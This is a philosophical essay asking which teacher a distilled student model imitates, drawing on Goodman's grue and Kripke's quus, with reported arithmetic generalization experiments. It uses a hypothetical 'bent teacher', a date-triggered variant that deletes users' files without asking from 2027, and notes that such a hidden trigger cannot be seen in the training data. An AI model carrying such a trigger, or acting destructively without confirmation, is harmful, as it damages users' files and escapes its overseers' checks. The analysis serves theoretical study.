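# Which Teacher Is a Student Model Imitating? Rule-Following, Grue and Behavior Outside the Training Data

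## Training a student on a teacher's outputs, and the puzzles of plus and grue

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it mainly to save money. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the leading laboratories routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers. Competitors can also distill a company's models without permission. In the same post, Anthropic accused three other laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models.

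The record of sixteen million exchanges is finite, and the student will meet inputs that nobody ever gave the teacher. Many possible teachers fit the record equally well but differ on those inputs. Does any fact make it true that the student is imitating one of them rather than another? Two older philosophical puzzles have the same structure. Nelson Goodman's, from the middle of the twentieth century, concerns induction, or inferring from observed cases to new ones. Saul Kripke's, from 1982, concerns what it is to follow a rule.

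### What the training fixes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that might come next (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). After "To be or not to", for example, a good model gives "be" a high probability. To produce a whole reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. We can therefore treat a model as a function from a text to a list of probabilities. In this section, $p(v \mid c)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to token $v$ after text $c$, and $q_\theta(v \mid c)$ is the student's, where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

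To distill the teacher, developers take a finite list of texts $c_1, \ldots, c_N$, obtain the teacher's probabilities at each one, and adjust $\theta$ until the student's probabilities come close. The usual measure of closeness, in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026), and *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) among others, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaged over the sample, it gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

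$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v} p(v \mid c_i)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid c_i)}{q_\theta(v \mid c_i)}$$

The inner sum compares the two models at one text, and the outer sum averages over the texts. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and the teacher gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A student that gave them 0.5 each would have a loss of about 0.37 at that text (with natural logarithms), while a student that gave "yes" only 0.01 would have a loss of about 3.8. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes this pattern: this form of the loss heavily penalizes a student that assigns a low probability to a token the teacher rates as likely. The loss is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities at every text in the list.

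Developers often lack the teacher's full list of probabilities. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* distinguishes an online setup, where the teacher runs alongside the student and supplies every probability at every step, from an offline one, where the developers store only the teacher's $K$ largest probabilities in advance. Somebody who queries a rival's model over the internet may get only text. The dataset is then like the one in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), a fixed list of prompts with the teacher's responses, and training on it raises the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher produced. The less information the dataset contains, the more possible teachers are consistent with it. But the puzzles arise even with the most complete data, so we can assume that the student has the teacher's exact probabilities at every sampled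 text.

Even then, the formula contains the teacher's values only at $c_1, \ldots, c_N$. A consistent teacher is any possible teacher, real or imagined, that would have produced the same training data. If the developers replace the actual teacher with a different consistent one and train again, the loss is the same for every setting of the weights. If they also keep the same seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data), every adjustment to the weights is the same too, and they get an identical student, apart from rounding differences between machines. Nobody could therefore tell by inspecting the student which consistent teacher had supplied its data.

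### How many teachers fit the data

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{1000}$, or about $10^{4699}$, possible texts exactly 1,000 tokens long, which is roughly a page or two. A billion distinct samples would cover about one in every $10^{4690}$ of these texts.

We can use this to count the possible teachers by considering one behavior that a teacher either shows or does not show on a given input, such as refusing a request. Either result on an unseen input is consistent with the record, so each unseen input doubles the number of possible teachers. Ten unseen inputs leave $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible teachers, and a hundred leave about $10^{30}$. All the unseen texts together leave about $2^{10^{4699}}$, counting only this one behavior.

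The doubling goes on just as fast when only sensible requests count, and a hundred of those are easy to find, so it matters little that nearly all of the $10^{4699}$ texts are gibberish no user would ever type. Most of the consistent teachers could not exist as networks of any ordinary size. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, far fewer than the number of functions. Most consistent teachers are therefore only mathematical objects, and most of them answer the unseen inputs without any pattern. But one orderly rival to the actual teacher is enough to create the puzzle, and people can build such rivals without much trouble.

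Another objection is that "unseen" covers too much. If the sample contains thousands of requests for pancake recipes, one more is hardly new. Millière and Buckner draw the usual distinction between interpolation, where the new input lies in a region that the training data cover well, and extrapolation, where the data give little or no support. The question of which teacher the student is imitating matters most for off-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that did not occur in the training data at all. But Millière and Buckner define interpolation by saying that the new cases are sufficiently similar to the training examples "under an appropriate notion of similarity", and asking which notion is appropriate is very close to asking Goodman's question.

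### An assistant and the year 2027

Suppose a company runs an assistant that manages users' files, and puts the current date at the top of every conversation. The company records ten million conversations, all dated 2026 or earlier. Whenever a user told the assistant to delete a file, the assistant asked for confirmation first. The company trains a student on this record, and the student matches it perfectly.

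A second teacher could give exactly the same probabilities as the actual assistant in any conversation dated 2026 or earlier, but delete files at once, without asking, from January 1, 2027. A bent teacher, like this one, is a consistent teacher that differs from the actual one only on inputs outside the training data. An engineer could make this one in an afternoon by writing a small program that reads the date and passes conversations from 2026 or earlier to the original assistant and later ones to a copy adjusted to delete without asking. If the company had recorded its ten million conversations from that program, it would have the same data and, given the same seed, the same student.

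Most engineers would bet that the student will still ask for confirmation in January 2027, and they may well be right. It is harder to explain why that bet is reasonable and what would make it a mistake for the student to delete without asking, and these are two separate questions.

### Grue

Goodman introduced the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), in a passage that Kowalenko, in *The Putnam-Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, quotes. Fix some time $t$. A thing examined before $t$ is grue just in case it is green, and any other thing is grue just in case it is blue:

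$$\text{grue}(x) \iff \big(x \text{ examined before } t \text{ and green}\big) \text{ or } \big(x \text{ not examined before } t \text{ and blue}\big)$$

No stone has to change color to satisfy this. A blue emerald that lies underground until after $t$ is grue and always was. (Many writers, Kowalenko among them, work with a simpler version, green before a certain time and blue otherwise. On that version a stone that stayed grue would change color. Much the same puzzle arises.)

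Speaks (2006), in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, considers a case in which people have examined a thousand emeralds by time $t$ and found them all green. Since each was green and examined before $t$, each was also grue. If a generalization gains support from its instances, the thousand emeralds seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first implies that the next emerald out of the ground will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. According to Speaks, either the ordinary inference about green is no good, or there is some relevant difference between the two inferences that has yet to be found. Goodman thought there was a difference and looked for it in how people had used the two words.

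Older doubts about induction, especially David Hume's, concerned whether the future will resemble the past. Goodman was willing to grant that it will, but in the remark that Kowalenko cites, he was unsure how. If future emeralds were blue, they would still resemble past emeralds in being grue.

The assistant fits this pattern once there is a word for what the bent teacher does. A reply to a deletion request is careful if it asks for confirmation. It is bent-careful if it asks for confirmation in a conversation dated 2026 or earlier, or doesn't ask in a later one. All the recorded replies are both careful and bent-careful, so they are equally instances of "the teacher's replies are always careful" and "the teacher's replies are always bent-careful", which predict different replies in January 2027. Goodman's own definition is slightly different, because it separates examined things from unexamined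 ones, while the bent teacher separates conversations by date. A teacher that asked for confirmation in only the ten million recorded conversations would match his definition exactly. That teacher would also be consistent, though its rule would be less tidy.

Probability theory shows how little the record can do here. Let $T$ be the actual teacher, $T^*$ the bent one and $D$ the data. The two teachers give the data the same probability, so by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence,

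$$\frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(T^* \mid D)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(T^*)}$$

Ten million conversations rule out a huge number of other teachers, but they don't change the odds between these two, and another ten million from 2026 wouldn't either. Anyone who thinks the actual teacher is far more probable than the bent one, as nearly everyone would, must have thought so before seeing the conversations.

### Quus

Kripke's puzzle comes from his book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which develops an argument he found in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. It uses an invented arithmetical function, quaddition or "quus", whose definition appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* as follows:

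$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So 20 quus 30 is 50, while 3 quus 60 is 5, because 60 is not below 57. The function is odd, but the lecture slides *Kripkenstein* (2009) stress that it is exactly as well defined as addition.

Suppose a person who has only added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic tells her that she should have said 5 to keep using "+" as she always has. He claims that she used the sign to mean quus, which gives the same results as plus for numbers below 57 but gives 5 for 68 and 57. Her past answers cannot refute him, since they fit both plus and quus. Real people have added larger numbers than these, but everybody's past sums have some largest number in them, and the skeptic can define quus so that it differs from plus only beyond that number. His argument depends on a sentence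 that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*: "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which 125 is correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57, which the skeptic accepts. It is also the right answer to "68 + 57" if the speaker means addition by "+", and the skeptic challenges the assumption that she does. He grants that she remembers perfectly everything she has done and thought, and asks her to name any fact about herself, in that memory or elsewhere, that made it true that she meant plus. If there is no such fact, then on Sider's reconstruction of the argument it is not true that she meant plus.

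A satisfactory answer has to pick out plus over quus, and it has to show why 125 is what she *ought* to say, given what she meant. A description of what she did say or would say may not be enough to show this. Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, lists the second requirement among the constraints that Kripke places on any direct solution: an account of meaning has to leave room for error. Someone who forgets to carry the one and answers 115 still means addition by "+", and her answer can be wrong only because she meant something that 115 doesn't fit. Kripke spends most of the relevant chapter rejecting candidates for the fact that determines what she meant, including her dispositions (what she would say if asked).

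Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, carry the argument over to language models by letting the finite training data play the part of the speaker's finite past use. In the assistant's case the parts match up like this:

| | Cases so far | New case | Straight extension | Bent extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman | emeralds examined before $t$, all green | an emerald not examined before $t$ | green | blue |
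| Kripke | sums of numbers below 57 | 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |
| The student | conversations dated up to 2026 | a deletion request in 2027 | asks first | deletes at once |

Kripke's speaker can appeal only to her own past, whereas the student's data came from a particular model, which may still be stored on a company server. The company's records show which model that was. But the student would have turned out the same if a bent teacher had produced the same data. Anyone who says that the student is imitating the actual teacher still has to argue that producing the data is enough to make a model the standard for inputs that nobody sampled.

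### Evidence and error

Kripke himself pointed out that the word "grue" can be used to state either puzzle. Hacking (1993), in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'*, starts from that passage. Goodman asks why people should not predict that grass, which has been grue so far, will go on being grue. Kripke asks who is to say that "green" did not mean grue all along, in which case the word now properly applies to the sky. Goodman's question is about what to expect of grass, whereas Kripke's would remain even for a person who already knew the color of everything, because she could still wonder which things her word had been meant for.

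The student shows the same gap. Suppose that in January 2027 a user tells the student to delete a file and it does so at once. The behavior is now in the log, so nobody has to predict it, but it can still be described in two ways. The student may have been imitating the actual teacher and just made a mistake, like the person who forgot to carry the one. Or it may have been imitating the bent teacher all along and just reproduced that teacher's behavior perfectly. Observing more emeralds, files or log entries would not obviously settle which description is right, because they agree on everything the student did and disagree about the standard to hold it to. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare draw a similar distinction within Kripke's puzzle, between a projective side (which of the endlessly many new cases the word applies to) and a normative side (what makes one use correct and another incorrect).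 The normative side has no counterpart in Goodman.

Not everyone accepts the separation. Kowalenko argues that both puzzles are instances of a third, due to Hilary Putnam, who held that one can systematically reshuffle what the words of a language refer to without changing whether any sentence in it is true. He therefore concludes that philosophers need to solve all three together. In support, he can cite Kripke, who suspected that serious work on Goodman's problem might be impossible without considering Wittgenstein's. Grue and quus are clearly constructed in the same way, and a single answer might solve both puzzles. But "what should one expect?" and "what would count as a mistake?" would still be different questions. In the case of the student in January, there is no longer any need to ask what to expect, but the question of what would count as a mistake remains.

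Kripke's argument is easy to confuse with general doubts about induction. Barman and colleagues distinguish the two, yet when they consider an appeal to dispositions, their skeptic asks what justifies the assumption that new inputs will follow the same distribution as the training sample. That is a fair worry about evidence, and Hume or Goodman could have raised it, but it does not address what the model's standard is.

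For a student trained on finite data, then, there are three things to ask.

- What will the student do on a new input? This concerns the student's dispositions, and for any particular input that somebody can write down, the way to find out is to run the student on it. A log of ten million conversations from before 2027 is only indirect evidence, and nobody can run every input.
- Which teacher do the data support? This is Goodman's question, and it concerns someone who has the record and wants to infer what produced it. The answer could be the actual teacher even if the student goes on to delete files without asking, because a student can extend its data in a way that the data gave no good reason to expect.
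- Which teacher is the student imitating? This is Kripke's question. An answer has to say which model's behavior is the standard on inputs outside the sample, so that when the student deletes the file in January there is a fact about whether it has made a mistake.

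## The view that no fact decides which teacher is imitated

On one view, no fact decides which teacher the student is imitating. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Kripke reached a similar conclusion about what people mean by ruling out each fact that might make it true that somebody means plus by "+". He argued that each candidate either fits quus just as well or fails to make 125 the answer she ought to give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts ten candidates, four of which have close counterparts in a student model. Her past sums correspond to the training data, and the instructions she gave herself correspond to the system prompt. Her dispositions correspond to the weights, and the simplest account of her behavior corresponds to the shortest description of the student's behavior.

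Boghossian (1989) argues in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that the skeptic grants a speaker complete knowledge of her own past, so if she still finds nothing that makes it true that she meant plus, there is no such fact. Developers come unusually close to having this knowledge of a student model, because they can keep every training example and every weight, and can run the student on any input they like.

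### Kripke's candidates, one by one

The first candidate, past use, fails because her old sums fit both plus and quus, just as the company's ten million conversations fit both the actual teacher and the bent one.

She might reply that she learned addition as a procedure, not as a list of sums. To add $x$ and $y$, she counts out $x$ marbles in one heap and $y$ in another, pushes the heaps together and counts them all. The skeptic then asks what she meant by "count". Her past counting is finite too, and it also fits "quounting", which gives the same result as counting unless one of the two original heaps held 57 or more marbles, in which case it gives 5. If she explains "count" in other words, he can reinterpret those words in the same way.

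The company could write "Always ask for confirmation before deleting a file" in the student's system prompt, the text that a developer puts ahead of every conversation. This instruction would not rule out the bent teacher. All the student's training on confirmations came from conversations dated 2026 or earlier, so its handling of "always" fits the same two descriptions as its handling of deletion requests. The people who wrote the prompt presumably know what they meant by "always". If the skeptic disputes that, he is challenging human language rather than the student in particular.

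Her dispositions look more promising, because they cover sums that nobody has asked her. On this proposal, she means plus if she would answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, and quus if she would answer 5. Kripke had three objections.

- **Finitude.** Some numbers are so long that she would die before she had heard them out, and she has no disposition to add those. The skeptic can define a function that gives the sum for all the numbers she could handle in her lifetime and 5 for the rest, and everything she would ever say fits it. It doesn't help to add "if she had a bigger brain and lived long enough". Nobody knows what a person with such a brain would answer, and Kripke suggested that she might go insane or start following a quus-like rule. Nor does it help to add "if she carried out her intention to add", since the skeptic is asking what makes that her intention.
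- **Error.** Imagine someone who reliably answers 10 for 6 + 5, 11 for 6 + 6 and 12 for 6 + 7. Most people would say that she means addition and makes a systematic mistake. If her dispositions determine what she means, she must mean some other function and be getting it right every time.
- **Normativity.** Her dispositions describe what she would answer, and the skeptic asked what she *should* answer. Kripke thought that nearly all the objections to dispositions come down to this one.

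A student escapes most of the first objection. Every language model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so the number of texts it could ever receive is finite, although enormous. Its weights, together with the software that runs them, fix its probabilities for every one of those texts. There is no text within the limit that is too long for the student to have a disposition about. The other two objections apply to it in full. If its weights set its standard, then deleting a file without asking in January 2027 cannot be a mistake, because the weights produced the deletion. (Defenders of dispositions have replies, mostly about which dispositions should count.)

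Kripke argued that the skeptic's problem also applies to machines, even though engineers know how they work. He distinguished the program from the physical device. A program is a set of instructions, which the skeptic can reinterpret just as he reinterpreted "count". A physical calculator is finite, like a person, and it can also break. If a gear slips or a wire melts, the display can show a number that isn't the sum. The slipping gear obeys the laws of physics just as the turning one does, so nothing in the device itself makes the slip a malfunction. Whether it is one depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer had wanted the wire to melt, the device would be working perfectly when it did.

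The student is a file of numbers on a server. If a memory fault changes some of them and the student starts deleting files, the engineers can compare the damaged file with a stored copy and say that the server malfunctioned. But they cannot tell from the stored copy where training copied the teacher well and where it copied the teacher badly, because the stored copy contains only the numbers that training produced. Nobody chose those numbers one at a time. The developers intended only to make a model that behaves like the assistant. That intention may matter a great deal, but it is a fact about the developers, not about the file.

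Simplicity is the remaining candidate. Plus is simpler than quus, and the shortest program that reproduces the ten million conversations would very probably contain no line about 2027. Kripke thought that appealing to simplicity missed the point, because simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses when there is a fact for them to be about, and his skeptic denies that there is one. This argument rules out simplicity as evidence of which rule somebody follows, but it doesn't address the bolder proposal that being simplest is itself what makes a rule the one somebody follows.

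Kripke's elimination of candidate facts is also less complete for a student than for a person, because some of his requirements concern the speaker's own point of view. Besides room for error, Lawson lists three constraints on the fact: it must cover indefinitely many cases, the speaker must have access to it, and it must guide her. Access and guidance seem compelling when someone thinks about her own adding, but hardly anyone would insist that a student be able to cite the fact that makes the assistant its teacher. Without those two requirements, facts wholly outside the student become candidates, including facts about where its data came from, and Kripke's arguments about what is in a speaker's head do not rule these out.

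### The argument applied to language models

Barman and colleagues use Kripke's argument against the idea that an expression's meaning consists in the patterns of its use, an idea they think language models implement. They argue that a concept such as addition covers all future cases, so a system built only on finite past use cannot capture it. They then consider several ways to avoid this conclusion.

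One response appeals to dispositions, since training gives a model probabilities for new inputs as well as old ones. They reply that someone still has to show that the model's disposition is for plus rather than quus. This reply concerns evidence, as does their worry about whether new inputs resemble the training sample. But Kripke's points about error and normativity would stand even if an engineer knew every disposition the model had.

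Another is inductive bias, whatever makes a learner prefer one extension of its data to others that fit equally well. Engineers could try to build in a preference for the right extension. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, including addition. Barman and colleagues reply that this shows what people can program into a transformer, not that transformers have a general ability to follow rules or learn new ones.

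Barman and colleagues' most interesting reply concerns "learning in the limit", a branch of learning theory about learners who see more and more data. They object that an argument from this theory assumes the words in a learner's hypothesis keep the same meaning as the sample grows, which is what the skeptic disputes. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the student always asks before deleting. She guesses yes, tests it on one date after another, and switches to no at the first failure. She changes her mind at most once, and her guess is eventually right and stays right, although if the true answer is yes she can never be sure of it. Finite samples therefore seem able to lead her to a general rule. But if by "careful" she had meant bent-careful all along, the deletion in January would be one more confirmation of "the student is always careful", and she would have no reason to switch.

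That objection is sound, but it now applies to the engineer rather than the student, because it depends on there being no fact about what *she* means by "careful". If she does mean something definite, she could learn in the limit what the student does, but she would still not have learned which teacher's behavior the student is supposed to reproduce.

### Long sums

Barman and colleagues also trained six openly available language models, with between about 125 million and 7 billion weights, to add. They trained each model on 50,000 sums of numbers up to a certain length. Then they tested it on three groups of 2,000 sums: numbers of the trained lengths, numbers one or two digits longer, and numbers three or four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each group, in that order, averaged over three training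 runs.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Numbers as ordinary text | Numbers with added structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30 / 0 / 0 | 99.5 / 58 / 1.4 |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 59 / 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 95 / 16 / 0 | 99 / 59 / 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94 / 0.1 / 0 | 98 / 27 / 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76 / 0 / 0 | 98.5 / 73 / 10 |
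| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99 / 14 / 2 | 99 / 34 / 8 |

When numbers are written as ordinary text, accuracy mostly falls to zero or near zero as soon as the numbers are longer than those in training. GPT-2 small and OPT-125M had not learned to add the shorter numbers well either, so their accuracy had less room to fall. With added structure, the collapse comes a digit or two later.

Barman and colleagues refer to six remedies but don't number them, and on the most natural count, two are the kinds of structure in the table. For the three smallest models, they replaced each number with a single token that encodes its value and added a separate decoder that writes the answer from the last digit backward. For the other three, they kept the text and added numerical information to it. They tried a third remedy on Qwen3-0.6B, marking which column each digit belongs to. This includes no instruction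 for carrying, but it raised accuracy on numbers three or four digits too long from 0 to 34 percent.

They tested the other three remedies on a different task, deciding whether every number in a list is positive. They put the checking procedure into the prompt of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, trained small networks on the intermediate steps of the check as well as its results, and replaced softmax, a standard scoring function in such networks. The procedure in the prompt helped on short and medium lists, and training on intermediate steps helped on lists longer than those in training. In both cases accuracy still collapsed on long enough lists.

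An experiment by Barman and colleagues illustrates the case that Kripke's speaker makes against instructions. They gave several models a complete recursive rule for addition and asked them to write down every step and then the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, and 39 of 100 at 35 digits, but only 24 of the 90 correct answers came with a correct record of the steps. Asked for 55,900 + 40,560, the model wrote a zero in place of each digit of the result, ended in a state that would have returned 100,000, and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Although it had been given the rule, it apparently reached the sum by some other method.

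These models are small or mid-sized by 2026 standards, and the Qwen models took the recursive test with extended reasoning switched off. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that tools or stronger built-in structure might raise the limit. They also note that working with longer numbers takes two abilities, representing the number and carrying out the procedure on it, which their experiments do not fully separate.

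### Failure by whose standard?

No prediction about accuracy follows from Kripke's argument, although Barman and colleagues write that accuracy collapses on longer inputs "as the plus/quus problem predicts". If a model had added million-digit numbers perfectly, the skeptic would have defined a quus that differs from plus starting at two million digits. He would reach the same conclusion whether the models passed or failed, so neither result can be evidence for it.

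People fail on long sums too. Hardly anyone can add two 30-digit numbers in her head, but nobody concludes that there is no fact about what she means by "+". We say that she lost track, and calling her answer wrong assumes that addition is the standard for it. Barman and colleagues likewise chose tasks for which "the correct extension of each rule is independently specified", and scored the models against that. If there were no fact about which function a model was supposed to be computing, a score of zero would show only that its outputs differed from a function the experimenters had in mind, not that it had failed to follow a rule.

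A philosopher who thinks that dispositions determine the rule could even welcome the results. On that view, a model that adds correctly up to six digits and then goes wrong in a stable way is following a rule other than addition, and the experiments show roughly where the two rules start to differ.

The experiments do support two more modest claims. The abacus-style model and the plain one trained on sums of the same lengths but behaved very differently on longer sums, so what a model does beyond its data depends on more than the data. A high score on slightly longer numbers is also poor evidence about performance on much longer ones, which is the lesson for testing that Barman and colleagues mainly want to draw. Both claims are about what a model will do, and a person could accept them while holding that the model has a definite standard that it fails to meet.

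### Correction by a community

Kripke accepted that no fact makes it true that someone means plus, but he thought people could still say that they mean things, because such talk does not need such a fact. He credited this solution to Wittgenstein. He described when people are entitled to assert "she means addition", rather than when it would be true. A parent may say it of a child once the child's answers agree with everyone else's in enough cases. If the child later says that 68 + 57 is 5, the parent may say that she got it wrong. If we consider the child entirely alone, there is nobody to disagree with her, and whatever seems right to her has to count as right. Kripke therefore concluded that meaning something requires a community whose members mostly respond alike and correct one another.

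It is doubtful whether a student belongs to such a community. Its weights usually stay fixed once training ends, a point Barman and colleagues emphasize. They contrast a speaker, whom an ongoing practice holds to a rule, with a model under test, which faces only a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) goes further and argues that language models take no part in the practice, however well they perform. On this view, making a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge you, penalize you and stop taking your word for things. No amount of good behavior can show that a model occupies this position, because occupying it is not a skill. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

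In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, Esanu worries about what happens to a model without enough correction. She uses an example of imitation from researchers at DeepMind. One of two boxes contains a candy bar and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the candy. A model trained on the expert's record learns that whichever box is opened contains candy. When the model has to choose for itself, it can only guess, but it treats its own choice as a sign of where the candy is, just as it treated the expert's. Esanu argues that language models that continue their own text in this way may drift toward a "private language" in a weak sense, one that departs systematically from human language. She thinks training on human feedback reduces the drift without removing its cause.

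Other writers credit models with more. Fenoglio's survey of the debate cites philosophers who think a sufficiently complex system could have the capacity for normative judgment that moral agency requires. It also cites Mollema, who holds that language models are language users in a functional sense but warns against ascribing psychological states to them. There is some support for this side, since many students are corrected by human feedback during training. Even with frozen weights, a student can respond to correction within a conversation. For example, if a user complains that it should have asked, it can ask the next time. Fenoglio would answer that the student has nothing at stake when the user complains, and that the user alone decides whether the complaint is fair.

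Kripke's account may not need to settle this dispute. It requires people who are entitled to say that the student is right or wrong, and users and engineers can do that whether or not the student belongs to their community. The harder problem is that their verdicts may not be about the teacher. Suppose the actual assistant has an unnoticed bug that would make it delete files without asking on February 29, 2028. If the student asks for confirmation that day, the users will say that it did the right thing. But if it was supposed to imitate the assistant, it has just made its first mistake. The users are judging whether the student behaved well, which can differ from whether it did what the teacher would have done.

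Engineers who compare students with their teachers have a different practice, which does concern imitation. Boghossian objects that the skeptic's conclusion does not require the conditions for attributing meaning to mention a community. People could simply follow a rule that lets them say Jones means addition if he has answered most arithmetical questions so far with the sum. The corresponding rule for students would let them say a student is imitating a teacher if its outputs have matched that teacher's on most of the inputs tested so far. Engineers do talk roughly like this. But given the student's record before 2027, the same rule would also let them say that it is imitating the bent teacher. Nobody would in fact say that, and if Kripke's solution is correct, no fact underlies that habit of speech.

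Boghossian also doubts that the solution can show, as Kripke wanted, that every possible language depends on a community. The solution abandons any account of what would make attributions of meaning true, so it can only describe how people actually make them. Such a description could show at most that our own language depends on a community.

### Can the skeptic state his view?

Boghossian's more basic worry is about coherence. If no fact ever makes it the case that someone means something, then it seems that nobody means anything, including the person who says so, and the thesis appears to undermine its own statement. The skeptic cannot avoid this problem by appealing to thoughts instead of words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains, a desire to smoke one brand of cigar is satisfied only by that brand, so an argument that there are no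 facts about which rule someone follows may also show that there are no facts about what she wants or believes.

Kripke's assertion conditions were meant to meet this worry. If a sentence can be legitimate without any fact corresponding to it, the skeptic's own sentences can be legitimate too. The skeptic can also say that he asserts nothing and only draws out what follows from his opponents' idea of meaning. But when premises lead to a conclusion nobody can coherently accept, the natural response is to give up a premise. Boghossian gives up the assumption that facts about meaning must consist in facts of some other kind. He holds that facts about meaning exist and are irreducible. Kripke had admitted that a proposal of this sort might be irrefutable, but he called it "desperate" and complained that it leaves the state of meaning addition by "plus" mysterious.

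A person who makes the skeptical claim only about student models does not undermine her own words, because she can mean something definite by them and still deny that any fact makes the actual teacher the student's standard. But she needs a reason that applies to students and not to people, since Kripke's steps eliminate the same candidates in both cases. She might say that people correct one another and a frozen student takes no part in this, or that people have intentions and a file of weights has none. Either way, she gives up Kripke's argument as it applies to people. She also has to explain why the developers' practices and intentions cannot supply the student's standard from outside. Boghossian's own solution is not much use to her opponents, because an irreducible fact that a list of numbers is imitating the assistant is much harder to believe in than an irreducible fact about what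 a person means, which is at least a familiar idea.

Hannah Ginsborg tries to answer Kripke without appealing to irreducible meanings or an inner instruction. According to Lawson, she finds in Wittgenstein the idea that people have a natural ability to "go on in the same way", and to recognize a "primitive normative fit" between new behavior and what came before. A child who has counted by twos to 40 and now says 42 may take 42 to be what belongs there, although she could not state any rule that requires it. Her sense of fit is primitive because it doesn't depend on grasping the rule first. If this is right, the child is disposed to say 42 and also takes it to be appropriate, and the regress of instructions doesn't begin.

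The skeptic can reply that a person with quus-like dispositions would find 5 just as fitting as an answer to 68 + 57. If her sense of fit can never be wrong, there is no difference between seeming right and being right. If it can be wrong, something else must determine when it is. Ginsborg's defenders can refuse to look for anything further, arguing that every explanation has to stop somewhere and that this is a better place than most.

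The proposal may suit children, but it is hard to apply to student models. A student that gives a high probability to asking for confirmation is disposed to ask. If it is then asked whether its reply was appropriate, its answer is one more output of the same weights. A student that deletes files in January may well add that deleting was appropriate. Fenoglio makes the related point that when language models report on their own internal states in experiments, a report can be reliable without being a commitment that the model has to defend.

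### Asking the teacher

Kripke's speaker cannot consult her past intention about a sum she had never considered. Her memory contains no answer to it, and if she works one out now, the skeptic will say that she is relying on her present understanding of "+". The student's developers are better off if they still have the assistant. They can write the date January 4, 2027 at the top of a conversation, ask the assistant to delete a file, and read off its probabilities. If the assistant asks for confirmation and the student doesn't, the two models differ on that input. The developers can establish this by comparing two lists of numbers, without interpreting anyone's words.

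Anyone with access to a stored teacher can run it on any input, however strange. Kripke's skeptic can say that the speaker's past contains nothing about 68 + 57, but he can't say the same of a stored teacher, because its weights and software determine its output for every text it can take in. If the company deleted the assistant, or a rival that had copied it through a public service lost its account, nobody could then find out what the assistant would have done, but there would still be an answer.

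Running the assistant does not show that the assistant is the student's standard. Wright (2012) separates two questions that are often discussed together as rule-following: how someone can tell which rule she used to follow, and how she can tell what the rule she grasps requires in the case at hand. Running the assistant answers the second question for the student if the assistant sets the rule. But an engineer can also run the bent teacher on the same request and watch it delete the file. She then has two models that disagree about January and a student that agrees with one of them. To say that the student has made a mistake, she needs a reason for holding it to the assistant, and she won't find one by running either model again.

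## The view that the student's own behavior and inner workings decide it

An engineer can see what the student does with a deletion request dated January 2027 by running it, but this won't show her which model it ought to match. Some philosophers hold that facts about what a speaker does or would do are enough to settle what she means. On their view, a speaker means plus by "+" if she is disposed to answer with sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reductive dispositionalism and lists it as one of the two most discussed direct answers to Kripke. The other, which Boghossian favors, is that facts about meaning do not reduce to facts of any other kind. The view corresponding to dispositionalism is that a student is imitating whichever teacher best fits its behavior on both new and recorded inputs, and that its inner workings settle any cases its behavior leaves open.

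### What a frozen network would do

Kripke's objection that some numbers are too long for a person to hear out has little force against a network, which has definite probabilities for every text that fits in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). A network's dispositions are also easier to examine than a person's, because an engineer can clear the student's conversation between questions so that one doesn't affect the answer to the next. A person who has just worked out 68 + 57 may approach 68 + 58 differently because of it.

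The engineer can't compare the student with its teacher on every input, but she can use a sample to estimate how often they agree. If she draws 10,000 inputs at random from some set, the share on which the models agree will be within one percentage point of the share for the whole set about 95 percent of the time, however large the set is. But a sample of that size has a 99 percent chance of missing behavior that occurs on only one input in a million.

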